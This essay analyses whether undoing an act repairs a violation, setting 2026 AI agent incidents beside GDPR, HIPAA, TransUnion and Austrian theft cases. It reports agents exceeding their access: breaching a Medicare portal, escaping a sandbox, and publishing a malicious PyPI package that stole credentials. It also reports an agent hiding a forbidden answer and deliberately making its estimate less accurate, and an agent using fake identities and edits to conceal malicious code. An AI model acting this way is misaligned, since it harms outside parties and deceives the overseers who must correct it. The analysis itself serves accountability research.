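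Meta rated the exposure a "Sev 1" incident, its second-highest severity level. This suggests that the company considers what could have happened as well as what did, although staff may have chosen the rating before they knew whether anyone had misused the access.

Employees can also object to an exposure before anyone misuses it. *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* describes another internal exposure at Meta, of data collected from employees' laptops. The month before, more than 1,600 employees had signed a petition against the collection, partly because of the risk of "unauthorized disclosure". After the exposure, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that the programme had fallen short of the standards in its own privacy review.

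Dana also overlooks the cause of the mistake. Removing Omar's permission does not correct the advice that led her to grant it. If the agent's answer is still on a forum, another employee can follow it and expose the same records again.

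## Private information disclosed and then retrieved

When Dana removed Omar's permission at 12:00, he lost access to the customer records. If he had read them at 11:00, though, he would still know what they contained. AI agents have caused such disclosures both by publishing material that its owner wanted to keep private and by reading material that its owner had closed to them.

### A public gist and a Medicare portal

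Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a language model released only to selected partners, lists several incidents from internal use of earlier versions. In one, the model was preparing code-related material for a user inside the company and, against the user's intent, posted it as a public gist (a GitHub page for sharing a short piece of code or text). Anthropic describes this as recklessly leaking internal technical material. Its one-sentence account omits how long the gist stayed online and whether anyone opened it.

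Deleting the page does not remove what readers have already learned or saved, so whether anyone opened it matters more than whether Anthropic deleted it. If nobody opened it, deleting it would have been an almost complete repair.

In the second incident, in June 2026, an OpenAI agent read non-public data while researching public spending on medicines in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament. The agent first tried to get non-public data from a national health institute and failed. It then turned to a website where Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, publishes statistics. It found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password, and retrieved both public and non-public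 data.

| Date in eastern Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal at around 4 or 5 am |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff read the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness exists |
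| 24 September | The government announces the breach |

Other reports give slightly different dates. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) puts the access on 18 June, which was still the date in America. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August, and time zones may explain that difference too. Whichever dates are right, OpenAI knew about the access for roughly four weeks before it told the government.

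Reading a file does not change it, so Services Australia had nothing to restore from a backup and no missing record to alert its staff. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach.

The agent made one change to the server. According to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, quoted in Information Age, it created a small test file and read it back. Deleting that file would return the server to its earlier state and satisfy the end-state rule "leave the server as you found it". But the agent would still have read files it had no authority to read, and OpenAI would still have had the data.

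Australian ministers described the harm and the violation separately. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calls the impact "relatively minor", while Prime Minister Anthony Albanese calls the situation "obviously unacceptable". Both can be right. OpenAI said the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, but the agent had still got around blocks that, in Albanese's words, were telling it "no".

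The government also asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected website. Moving the data makes a repeat less likely but does not make what the agent retrieved secret again.

### Why knowledge cannot be recalled

Suppose a payroll file shows which of eight salary bands Dana is in. Before Omar opens the file, he cannot rule out any of the eight. Afterwards, he can rule out seven. If K is the set of possibilities that Omar cannot rule out, and E is the set of possibilities that match what the file says, then reading the file has this effect:

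K after reading = K before reading ∩ E

The symbol ∩ means that only the possibilities in both sets remain. The company can delete the file, revoke Omar's permission or take back a printout, but none of these steps puts the other seven salary bands back into K, because that would require Omar to forget what he learned.

The company cannot make Omar forget Dana's salary by a deadline, though he may no longer remember it in a year. If he says he has forgotten it, the company has no good way to check.

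As with a recovered database, the verdict depends on what counts as part of the system. Revoking access returns the company's folder to its prior state, but it doesn't remove what Omar learned from reading the file.

One of two common substitutes is to make the knowledge useless, as a company does when it revokes a published key. In a test of Mythos Preview, a simulated user told an early version to escape from an isolated computer and send the researcher a message. The model succeeded and then, without being asked, posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites. Fixing the weakness would likewise make those details much less dangerous, even if some readers had saved them. This approach does not work for a patient's diagnosis, because the hospital cannot replace it with a new one.

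The other substitute is to restrict what the reader does with the information, for example through a confidentiality agreement or a court order to disregard privileged documents sent by mistake. This can prevent a good deal of harm, but the reader still knows the information, and it may affect decisions in ways nobody can detect.

Anthropic reports a case that shows how hard it is to set knowledge aside. An early version of Mythos Preview accidentally obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a method it had been told not to use. The model concealed this instead of reporting it and declining to answer. It tried to solve the question independently, and reasoned that its final answer should not be too accurate. Even if a model had honestly tried to ignore the answer, nobody could have told how much the answer had influenced its estimate.

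Software may seem like an exception because a language model can lose information more completely than a person can forget it. The model works from the text in its context, which is gone once the run ends and the developer deletes its records. If no one has used the run for training, a new copy of the model starts without the information.

The Medicare case shows the limits of deleting the data an agent took. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agent was running during internal training and evaluation exercises. If OpenAI had trained a model on that run, the model could retain some trace of the data. OpenAI's staff found the incident by reviewing records of past runs, so they may have seen some of the data too. Those records are the best evidence of what the agent took, so a developer that deletes them to undo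 the disclosure makes it harder for the owner to find out what was disclosed.

### Half an hour at an electronics shop

Courts have had to decide how to treat a disclosure that is quickly reversed. Case C-687/21, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in January 2024, involved a man who bought a household appliance on credit from a branch of the electronics chain Saturn in Germany. The paperwork contained his name, address, employer, income and bank details. At the collection counter, another customer jumped the queue, and staff gave that customer the appliance and the papers. They soon noticed the mistake and recovered everything within about half an hour. The company, MediaMarktSaturn, offered the buyer free delivery, but he considered this inadequate and sued.

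The same mistake and the same half hour affected the appliance and the papers differently. The other customer no longer had the appliance once staff recovered it, but might still have had a photograph of the papers or remembered the buyer's income. Recovering the papers fully repaired the mistake only if the other customer had neither read nor copied them.

The buyer relied on Article 82 of the GDPR, which gives people a right to compensation. As the Court of Justice interprets it, a claimant has to show that someone infringed the regulation, that the claimant suffered damage, and that the infringement caused the damage. The national court then applies that interpretation to the facts.

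On infringement, the Court held that giving the papers to the wrong customer was not enough, by itself, to show that the company's security measures were inappropriate. The GDPR requires organisations to take appropriate precautions, and an employee of a careful company can still make a mistake. However, the company has to prove that its precautions were appropriate. The quick recovery does not prove this, because conscientious staff may retrieve papers quickly and still have a bad procedure for checking names at the counter.

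The Court said that if the other customer is shown not to have become aware of the buyer's data, the buyer has not suffered damage merely because he fears that the customer copied the papers before returning them and might one day misuse the data. It described this risk as purely hypothetical.

So the buyer could lose his claim even if the company had infringed the GDPR. The Court also held that the seriousness of an infringement does not affect the amount of compensation under Article 82, because compensation is meant to make good the damage and not to punish. Regulators setting a fine under Article 83, however, must consider what the organisation did to reduce the damage, so the half-hour recovery could count in the company's favour even if the infringement stood.

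The ruling is difficult to apply in practice because half an hour is long enough to read a credit agreement several times or photograph it. The other customer may well have paid more attention to the appliance than to the papers, but the German court would need some evidence of this before it could treat the papers as unread.

### About a year in a public register

In case C-200/23, decided in October 2024, the same court dealt with a longer and much wider disclosure. A woman called OL in the judgment was a partner in a small Bulgarian company. When the company registered, the state agency that runs the commercial register put the company's founding document online. The document included her identity number, identity card details, address and signature, although the law did not require the agency to publish all of these.

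OL asked the agency to remove her data in July 2021. The agency wanted her to supply a copy of the document with the details blacked out. In February 2022, about a year after publication, it removed the identity number, card details and address on its own initiative, but left her name and signature. A Bulgarian court awarded her 500 leva, about €255, for the fear, anxiety and powerlessness she had felt. The agency appealed, and the appeal court asked the Court of Justice a series of questions.

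The Court held that the agency could not have a practice of refusing every such request on the ground that the person had not supplied a redacted copy. Its answer on infringement did not depend on the later removal. It left the Bulgarian court to check the remaining conditions.

The Court held that temporarily losing control of personal data because it was publicly available online may be enough to constitute non-material damage. OL had to demonstrate that she had actually suffered such damage, however small, but not any further tangible consequence, such as someone using her identity number to open an account.

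Under the judgment in the Bulgarian case, a person may therefore be able to recover compensation for a temporary disclosure, but the judgment in the German case describes facts on which such a claim fails. The length of the disclosure only partly explains the difference. In the German case, one identifiable person had the papers, and the Court was considering what follows if that person never became aware of their contents. Anyone could have read the Bulgarian register, so the agency had no particular recipient to ask and could not retrieve copies that people might have saved.

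The claimants had also sought compensation for somewhat different things. The German buyer pointed to what might happen later, while OL pointed to distress she had already felt, and a court had accepted her account. These overlap, because the buyer was presumably worried too and OL's distress was partly about what might happen later. The cases differ more clearly in whether the worry had a reasonable basis. In an earlier judgment from December 2023, the Court had told national courts to check whether a claimant's fear of misuse is well founded. Fear about an open register is easier to justify than fear about papers that nobody read.

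Compensation may be small. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 could be appropriate for loss of control alone. The case concerned data that outsiders had collected from Facebook profiles and published.

### "Actually acquired or viewed"

American health-privacy rules use similar facts to decide whether an organisation has to tell patients about a disclosure. Section 164.402 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines a breach as a use or disclosure of health information that the privacy rules do not permit and that compromises the information's security or privacy. An impermissible disclosure counts as a breach unless the organisation demonstrates a low probability that the information was compromised. It has to consider at least these factors:

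- what information was involved, including how easily someone could identify the patient
- who used it or received it
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the organisation has mitigated the risk.

An exception also applies when the organisation believes in good faith that the recipient could not reasonably have retained the information.

The Department of Health and Human Services, which wrote the rules, has published examples that make the line clearer.

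| What happened | How the department treats it |
|---|---|
| A nurse gives a patient someone else's discharge papers and quickly takes them back | Not a breach, if the nurse can reasonably conclude that the patient could not have read or kept the information |
| A stolen laptop is recovered, and a forensic examination shows that nobody opened the records on it | The organisation can conclude that nobody acquired or viewed the information |
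| An organisation posts records to the wrong person, who opens the envelope and phones to report the mistake | The person has acquired and viewed the information |

The nurse's case closely resembles the one at the electronics shop. The envelope is more instructive because the recipient is honest and may send every page back, but she has already read them. Her honesty has some weight under the other factors, and a promise not to use the information could reduce the risk further.

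An organisation may have broken the privacy rules even when an event is "not a breach" in this sense, because the definition applies only to disclosures that those rules do not permit. If a hospital gives one patient's papers to another and a nurse takes them back in ten seconds, the hospital may not have to notify anyone, but it still disclosed the papers.

Whether the probability of a compromise is low often depends on logs. Let p be the chance that someone read the information, as estimated before checking the log, and let q be the chance that the log would have recorded a read. If the log shows nothing, the remaining chance that someone read the information is:

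p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

The numerator is the chance that someone read the information and the log did not record it. The denominator is the chance that the log is empty for any reason. The results below use an illustrative value of 30% for p.

| Chance that the log would record a read | Chance that someone read it, given an empty log |
|---|---|
| 0% (no useful log) | 30% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% |
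| 99% | 0.4% |

The regulation does not set a numerical threshold for "low", but an organisation with the log in the last row has a much better case than one with no log, even if both withdrew the information equally fast. For the Mythos gist, a record of page views would therefore be more useful than an exact time of deletion. In the Medicare case, logs could only have confirmed what OpenAI already knew, that its agent had read the files.

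### Files that never left the company

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a 2021 United States Supreme Court case, nobody outside the company had read the information in dispute because the company had never sent it out, so nobody had to retrieve it.

TransUnion, a credit-reporting agency, sold an alert that told lenders when a customer's name matched one on a government list of suspected terrorists, drug traffickers and other people American firms may not do business with. The alert compared only first and last names, so it flagged many innocent people. A class of 8,185 people sued, claiming among other things that TransUnion had not followed reasonable procedures to keep their files accurate. During the period at issue, TransUnion sent misleading reports on 1,853 of them to potential creditors. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but TransUnion did not send those files to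 any creditor.

To have standing to sue in federal court, a person must have suffered a concrete harm. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the 1,853 had standing for this claim and the 6,332 did not. It compared the unsent files to an insulting letter left in its author's desk drawer. It also held that the risk of future disclosure alone could not support a claim for damages, although it may justify a court order to prevent the harm.

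The Court assumed, for this claim, that TransUnion had broken the statute in its handling of all 8,185 files, but 6,332 class members still lost because they had not shown a concrete harm.

The dissenting justices had two good objections. Justice Thomas argued that Congress had given each person a right to reasonable procedures, and that a violation of someone's own legal right had traditionally been enough for that person to sue. Justice Kagan doubted that the risk was so speculative, given that TransUnion's business was selling credit reports. Her point is weaker for information that someone has securely withdrawn. TransUnion still had the files and could have sold a report the next day, whereas the nurse's patient no longer has the discharge papers.

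The plaintiffs argued that TransUnion's own employees, and the firms that printed its letters, had seen the alerts. The majority replied in a footnote that the cases they cited generally required evidence that a document was "actually read and not merely processed". By analogy, a program that copies a public gist into an archive may not count as a reader. But a person can open the archive later, and the Court was not considering AI agents, which process a document and may also act on its contents.

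### When nobody can tell whether anyone read it

Under these legal tests, quickly recovering information that no one has read can defeat a claim for damage or remove a duty to notify, but it does not show that anyone kept the rule. In the German case, the company still had to prove that its precautions were adequate. The test in the American health rules begins with a disclosure that was not permitted, and in *TransUnion* the Court assumed a violation. A company whose agent exposes private information should not treat a failed lawsuit as evidence that the agent behaved properly.

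The tests give different answers when the facts are unclear. Suppose a hospital's agent posts a patient's diagnosis as a public gist at 10:00. A staff member deletes it at 10:30, and the hospital has no record of who opened it.

- Under the American health rules, the hospital has to demonstrate a low probability of compromise. Without a record of views it will struggle to do so, and it will probably have to notify the patient.
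- If the patient seeks damages in an American federal court, she has to show a concrete harm. American courts have disagreed about how much exposed data proves by itself, but her claim will be harder without evidence of a reader.
- If the same thing happens in the European Union, she has to prove an infringement and actual damage. Real distress with a reasonable basis may be enough. The hospital could not rely on the German case unless something showed that nobody had read the diagnosis.

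The same missing record helps the hospital in one setting and hurts it in another. Giving an agent's operator the benefit of the doubt as a general policy would be unwise, because the operator decides what to log and would have a reason to keep poor records if a lack of evidence always counted in its favour.

The people affected also depend on the operator to tell them. Where the GDPR requires an organisation to notify the authority, the deadline is 72 hours after it discovers the breach. The American health rules allow no more than 60 days to notify patients. OpenAI sent its email about 29 days after its internal record, which would be far too late under the GDPR but within the American limit. Neither regime obviously applied, since OpenAI had found no evidence that its agent had accessed personal information. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after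 OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion.

OpenAI publicly apologised on 29 September for failing to respond properly to the incident, SBS News reports. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing the following week that the company had learnt it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times. Kwon also said new monitoring had allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about another improper access within 48 hours, Infobae reports.

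In November, the Australian government accepted a review's recommendation to make such reports compulsory. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of a news story, adds that companies reporting promptly are expected to receive some protection from penalties. Rewarding prompt reports seems sensible when an agent has only read something, since the company has little else to repair.

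In the Medicare case, a prompt report would also have let Services Australia start checking its portal sooner. The agent had got in through a weakness in the portal, and OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. Services Australia began checking the weakness only after reading OpenAI's email on 11 September. During those 30 days, anyone else who found the weakness could have used it.

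## A public act withdrawn after others have responded

For almost three months, nobody at Services Australia knew about the breach of its Medicare portal, so nobody there reacted to it. When an agent acts in public, however, strangers can respond within minutes. They may install what it has published, argue with it, investigate it or repeat what it said. Taking the publication down does not undo what those people have done.

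A third-party reaction is something that people or systems outside the agent's control do because of a violation, before anyone reverses it. In the example of the deleted contract, a colleague phoned the customer to say that no signed copy existed. Three incidents from 2026 caused many more such reactions, some of which continued long after the reversal.

### An hour in a public software library

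Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills by having them look for a secret hidden on a simulated network. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the Python package library, so that the fictional company in the exercise would install it.

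PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. One was a security company's scanner that installs new packages to check them for malware. The package collected credentials from the scanner, and the model used them to get into the company's database.

Removing the package prevented further installations, but the agent still had the credentials. It had no part in the removal and was preparing another package when its session ended.

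In September, Anthropic (2026) added that it believed all 15 systems belonged to security vendors, which had installed the package to inspect it. That makes the number less alarming, but the outcome may have been partly luck. The package's name came from a fictional company's documents, so few ordinary programmers would have had a reason to look for it.

The package was public for about an hour, and removing it did not alert everyone who needed to know. Anthropic found this incident and two similar ones in late July by reviewing 141,006 old test runs. Its models had broken into three organisations in all, and neither of the two that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had noticed. After finding a fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them. It also gave METR access to its records and staff for an independent investigation,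 initially for eight weeks.

### A rejected contribution to matplotlib

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, and helps decide what code goes into it. In February 2026, he turned down a contribution from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and he had set this task aside for beginners. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*).

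The agent's anonymous operator later published the file of instructions that defined its personality. Its "Only Real Rule" was, in coarser words, not to be unpleasant and not to leak private information. If the agent acted alone, its 1,100-word attack on a volunteer seems to break that rule. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted alone, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI.

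The agent soon published an apology that corrected its attack post, but it left the post online. The operator says the only guidance the agent received at that point was to "act more professional", and kept it running for six days after the attack. PyPI, by contrast, had withdrawn the package, but at least some of those affected received no correction.

Other people had already responded in several ways:

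- Shambaugh spent hours on the day of the attack writing a rebuttal.
- About a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its post and not to his account.
- Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never said or written. It then withdrew the article and admitted that an AI tool had made them up.
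- Within two hours of the story spreading on a popular forum, someone created a cryptocurrency named after the agent.

(Matplotlib's rule on human involvement already existed, so it was not a reaction to the attack.)

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, but he asked GitHub not to delete its account because he wanted a public record of what had happened. Deleting the agent's side of that record would have left a large public argument about events that nobody could check.

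### A student and an invented engineer

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July 2026 with internet access deliberately turned on. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it.

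Reuters (2026) identified the project as myNetwork, a network scanning program, and interviewed Sinan Can Demir, the student in Texas who noticed the code. Demir had been looking for projects to contribute to, and he posted a warning on the project's page. The agent replied that the code was harmless, and a second account, supposedly belonging to an engineer in Germany, agreed. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone.

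He tested the code in an isolated environment, confirmed that it was malicious and stood by his warning. The maintainer rejected the contribution. No user of myNetwork received the code, which makes this the best outcome of the three.

Before that, the agent had done something close to restoring the prior state. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the agent altered its submission after Demir's warning and claimed it had left the malicious code in by accident. If the change removed all of that code, the submission would have satisfied an end-state rule such as "the code must be safe when the maintainer decides". But the agent was still urging the maintainer to accept its work, so the edit served to hide the violation.

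The edit could also have made Demir look foolish. Anyone who arrived afterwards and did not check the earlier version would have seen harmless code and a student insisting it was a trap.

### Why undoing the act leaves the response in place

Call the agent's act *a*, its exact reversal *a*⁻¹, and someone else's response *b*. If nobody responds, *a* followed by *a*⁻¹ returns everything to where it started. If someone responds in between, and the response changes something other than what the agent changed, then:

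*a*, then *b*, then *a*⁻¹ = *b* alone

So even a perfect reversal removes what people responded to but leaves their responses in place. In the contract example, someone has phoned to say that the contract is missing, but it is back in its folder. On the myNetwork page, a warning about malicious code is attached to code that looks clean.

The reactions in these incidents are mostly of four kinds.

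| Reaction | Example | What a reversal can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the false state | Readers believe the agent's account of Shambaugh | Stop more people from relying on it |
| Defensive cost | Demir tests the code, Shambaugh writes a rebuttal | Limit further work, but not return the time |
| Retaliation or escalation | People try to sabotage the agent that attacked Shambaugh | Remove a reason to continue |
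| Lasting loss of trust | AISI restricts what agents can reach | Very little |

The scanners that ran the Mythos 5 package fall between the first two rows. Their owners installed it because it might be malicious, which is defensive work. But Anthropic believes the scanner that lost its credentials treated PyPI packages as safe to install, and to that extent its owner relied on the package being harmless.

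The evidence of retaliation is weaker. Kim Bruning, a commenter on Shambaugh's blog, wrote that people had filled the agent's pages with text meant to make Anthropic's models refuse to continue, and with hidden instructions meant for the agent. Shambaugh had found that chatbots often stopped when he asked them to research the incident. He blamed their safety filters, but Bruning thought the planted text was more likely the cause. If Bruning was right, the people retaliating against the agent also made it harder for its victim to research what had happened.

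Other software can also cause escalation. AISI found that one agent left accounts and files on GitHub with instructions for reusing them, and later agents working on the same challenge found and used them. GitHub has since removed what the agents left behind. Deleting the accounts and files would have prevented this reuse only if the first agent had done it before the later agents looked.

The cryptocurrency fits none of the four rows. Shambaugh suspects opportunists created it, and they presumably did not care whether the agent's post was true.

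Loss of trust differs from reliance. Readers who believed the agent's post relied on a claim about Shambaugh, and a good rebuttal gives them a reason to change their minds. AISI became more cautious because its agents really had targeted strangers, which remains true however well GitHub cleans up. Internet access used to be the default in this kind of test, but AISI now requires staff to justify giving it to an agent. It would be strange to call this caution a harm that a better repair should have prevented, since AISI had learnt something accurate.

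### Five minutes in April 2013

The best-measured case of a false public statement being quickly corrected involved human hackers, not an AI agent. On 23 April 2013, they took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, the American news agency, and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama.

| Time in New York | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:07 p.m. | The false tweet appears |
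| By about 1:10 p.m. | Virtually all American markets fall |
| 1:12 p.m. | AP announces that the tweet is false |
| About 1:22 p.m. | Twitter suspends the account, after about 4,000 retweets |

Reuters' *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message* is the source for the time of the fall, the Associated Press (2013) for AP's announcement, and ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013) for the suspension.

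The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell about 1%, from 14,697 to 14,554, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). KQED cites an estimate that the fall briefly took $136.5 billion off the value of the companies in a broader index, the S&P 500. Prices recovered within minutes, and the S&P 500 finished the day 1.04% higher, as IBTimes UK's *False Tweet Concerning White House Causes Brief Upheaval On Financial Markets* reports.

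The indexes returned to their earlier levels, but this did not reverse the trades people had made at the lower prices. Suppose an investor had $100,000 in a fund that follows the Dow. She sells at 14,554 because she believes the tweet, and receives about $99,027. Ten minutes later the Dow is back at 14,697, and buying back what she sold costs $100,000. She is $973 worse off and the people who bought from her are better off by the same amount, but the index shows neither the loss nor the gain.

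An exchange can cancel a trade. If it does not, the investor's sale stands even after AP's correction, which changed only what people believed about the White House. A trader quoted by the International Business Times thought the tweet had done "a lot of damage" despite the recovery.

Share prices are also unusually easy to restore, because traders who learn that a story is false can profit by buying the underpriced shares, which pushes the price back up. Nobody has a similar financial incentive to find readers who formed a low opinion of Shambaugh and change their minds.

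### Do people own their reactions?

A defender of the agent might say that it is responsible only for what it published, and that the people who responded are responsible for their own choices. Ars Technica's reporter chose to use an AI tool and did not check the quotations. The security company chose to let its scanner hold credentials while running unknown code.

The argument works well for Ars Technica. Its reporter apologised and took responsibility, which Shambaugh describes as accountability working as it should. The agent's attack gave the site a story to cover but did not require anyone to invent quotations.

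Treating other people's reactions as their own unrelated choices works badly where the agent was trying to produce those reactions. Mythos 5 published its package so that somebody's computer would run it. The package ran on different computers than intended, but that does not make the result an unrelated choice by their owners. In the AISI test, the agent invented an engineer to get the maintainer's approval. If the maintainer had given in, the decision would have rested on false information the agent supplied for that purpose.

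Many reactions fall between these cases, because the agent did not seek them but someone could have predicted them. Gandel (2013) points out in *Tweet Retreat* that almost a year before the AP hack, the futurist Jamais Cascio had predicted that hackers would cause this kind of crash by planting a false story on a news site, which automated accounts would then spread. People who set up trading programs to act on headlines bear some responsibility for what those programs do. This does not make the hackers any less responsible, since two parties can both be at fault for the same loss.

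Of all the work people do in response to an act, defensive work is the hardest to blame on them. Demir could have ignored the code and avoided an argument with two fake engineers. The decision to speak up was entirely his, but holding the resulting burden against him would penalise the response that prevented the worst outcome. AISI says its investigation found no evidence of real-world harm. That is a fair description if harm means compromised computers, but it leaves out the time and worry of the people who prevented it.

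### Can a quick correction prevent most reactions?

Suppose that, when a correction appears, a share F of the people who would eventually react have already done so. Suppose also that the correction reaches and convinces a share c of the rest. It then prevents this share of the reactions:

c × (1 − F)

The following figures are illustrative.

| Already reacted (F) | Reached and convinced (c) | Reactions prevented |
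|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 81% |
| 60% | 90% | 36% |
| 10% | 40% | 36% |

A correction that few people notice can fail as badly as a late one. Reach, as well as speed, helps explain why AP's correction worked so much better than Shambaugh's rebuttal. Traders were watching the news closely, so c was high for AP's correction, even though many had already sold. Shambaugh spent hours drafting his rebuttal on the day of the attack and says that it has worked "for now". But someone who followed a link straight to the agent's post might never see his side. Shambaugh noticed that people sided with the agent mostly where its post was linked directly, although the comments he came across are not a random sample.

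He also thinks he was unusually well prepared. He already knew how such agents worked, had removed his personal details from data brokers and had time to start writing at once. Even a quick correction requires the victim to spend effort defending themselves.

The wording of a correction matters as well as its speed, because a retraction that simply removes everything can create a new false belief while correcting the old one. Ars Technica first explained that its story "did not meet our standards". Shambaugh reports that some people took this to mean that the facts of the wider story were in doubt, when the problem was the quotations. He asked the site to restore the full article and state exactly what was wrong with it.

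Some reactions begin with the correction. When Anthropic told organisations that its models had broken into their systems, the organisations had to start fixing them. An operator that wanted to minimise visible reactions would therefore do best to make a silent repair. But the organisations needed to fix their systems as soon as the models broke in, and the disclosure only allowed them to begin.

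In the AISI test, nobody had to correct anything for myNetwork's users, because the code could not reach them until the maintainer accepted it. Such a check is much more reliable than a fast response, because F is still zero when the decision is made. PyPI had no equivalent check, so the package was available to everyone while PyPI's security systems were still analyzing it.

The agent can also receive the correction before it publishes anything. Anthropic's researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run from a point just before the model committed to its plan. Adding evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge this, but did not clearly change its actions. When the text explicitly stated that the host was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

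In a related test, the researchers reminded the model to deal only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder came just before its next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. Without a reminder, it never stopped. An instruction given at the start of a task may therefore have little effect by the time an agent is ready to publish, which in the run in question was after about 1,400 actions.

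## Property returned before anyone notices: liability and moral wrong after full repair

Suppose Lena, who works in a shop in Vienna, takes €500 from the till on Friday evening and puts €500 back on Monday morning, before anyone has counted the money or called the police. This is about the strongest case for the view that repair cancels a violation, and under Austrian law a court cannot punish her.

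### Active repentance in Austria

Section 167 of the Austrian Criminal Code deals with what it calls "active repentance" (*tätige Reue*). The text in JUSLINE's *§ 167 StGB Tätige Reue*, a page on an Austrian legal website, lists 25 property offences for which active repentance lifts criminal liability. They include theft, fraud, criminal damage, damage to data and disrupting a computer system. The main conditions are:

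- The offender makes good all the damage that the act caused, or signs a binding agreement to do so within a set time.
- The offender does this before the authorities learn of his or her guilt.
- Nobody forces the offender to do it, although the victim may have pressed for it.

If the offender breaks the agreement, criminal liability revives. An offender can also escape liability by confessing to the authorities and depositing the full amount with them. It lapses too if someone else repairs all the damage under the same conditions, either in the offender's name or as a participant in the offence, provided the offender has made a serious effort to repair it.

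For Lena, the rule works out as follows.

| What happens after Friday | Can a court punish her? |
|---|---|
| She puts back €500 on Monday, and the police know nothing | No |
| Her employer finds out and demands the money, and she pays before the police know | No |
| She repays only because she is afraid of prosecution | No |
| She repays on Monday, unaware that the police learned of her guilt on Sunday | Yes |
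| She puts back €400 | Yes |
| She signs an agreement to repay €500 by 1 June and misses the date | Yes |
| She confesses to the police and deposits €500 with them | No |
| She tries hard to raise the money, and her brother pays it all in her name before the police know | No |

Austria's Supreme Court, the Oberster Gerichtshof (OGH, 1979), held that active repentance needs no inner change of heart, so repaying to avoid prosecution counts. The OGH (2023) held that repair comes too late once the authorities know of the offender's guilt, even if the offender is unaware that they know. In a ruling published by JUSLINE, the court said that an agreement to repay must fix both the full amount and the due date, so it would make no difference if the defendant had, as claimed, agreed to repay in monthly instalments a sum that the parties still had to work out.

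The OGH (1995) limited "all the damage" to the direct loss, measured by an objective standard, so that an offender can tell how much to repay. An owner's lost profits may therefore not count.

Each act also needs its own repair. According to the OGH (1989), courts must check the conditions separately for every act in the charge. If Lena takes money on two Fridays and repays only one sum, a court can still punish her for taking the other.

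The rule does not require remorse, which makes more sense given its purpose. A 2008 ruling recorded under OGH (1987) describes that purpose as helping the victim get compensation quickly and simply. Lena's repayment does this whether she is sorry or only frightened, because her employer gets €500 back either way.

The rule does not require Lena to tell her employer anything, so she escapes punishment even if she puts the money back unseen. Her employer would probably want to know that she took money from the till, though. Section 167 is a reasonable guide to when the state should not punish someone, but it would be a poor guide for a company deciding what an employee or an agent should report.

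The rule on active repentance presupposes that a theft took place, just as compensation in Governatori's invented Privacy Act presupposes a violation. The OGH (1976) summarised the requirements as timely, complete and voluntary repair, and a ruling from the following year adds that some damage must have occurred first.

The list also excludes robbery and breaking into a computer system merely to read what is there. For a long time it excluded deliberate criminal damage too. The OGH (1974) said that paying for such damage did not free the offender from punishment, and rulings in 1980 and 1985 followed it. The law now treats deliberate damage like theft in this respect, which suggests that lawmakers chose where repair should count and could have chosen differently.

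### The same banknotes in England

Lena would fare worse under English law. Under the Theft Act 1968, theft is dishonestly taking someone else's property with the intention of permanently depriving them of it. In *R v Velumyl* (1989), the defendant had taken money from a safe and said that he intended to repay it. The Court of Appeal held that this did not prevent theft, because he meant to return an equal sum rather than the notes he had taken, and so intended to deprive the owner of those notes permanently. E-lawresources' *The Law of Theft*, a guide for students, cites the case for the rule that only a plan to return the same notes and coins would have made a difference.

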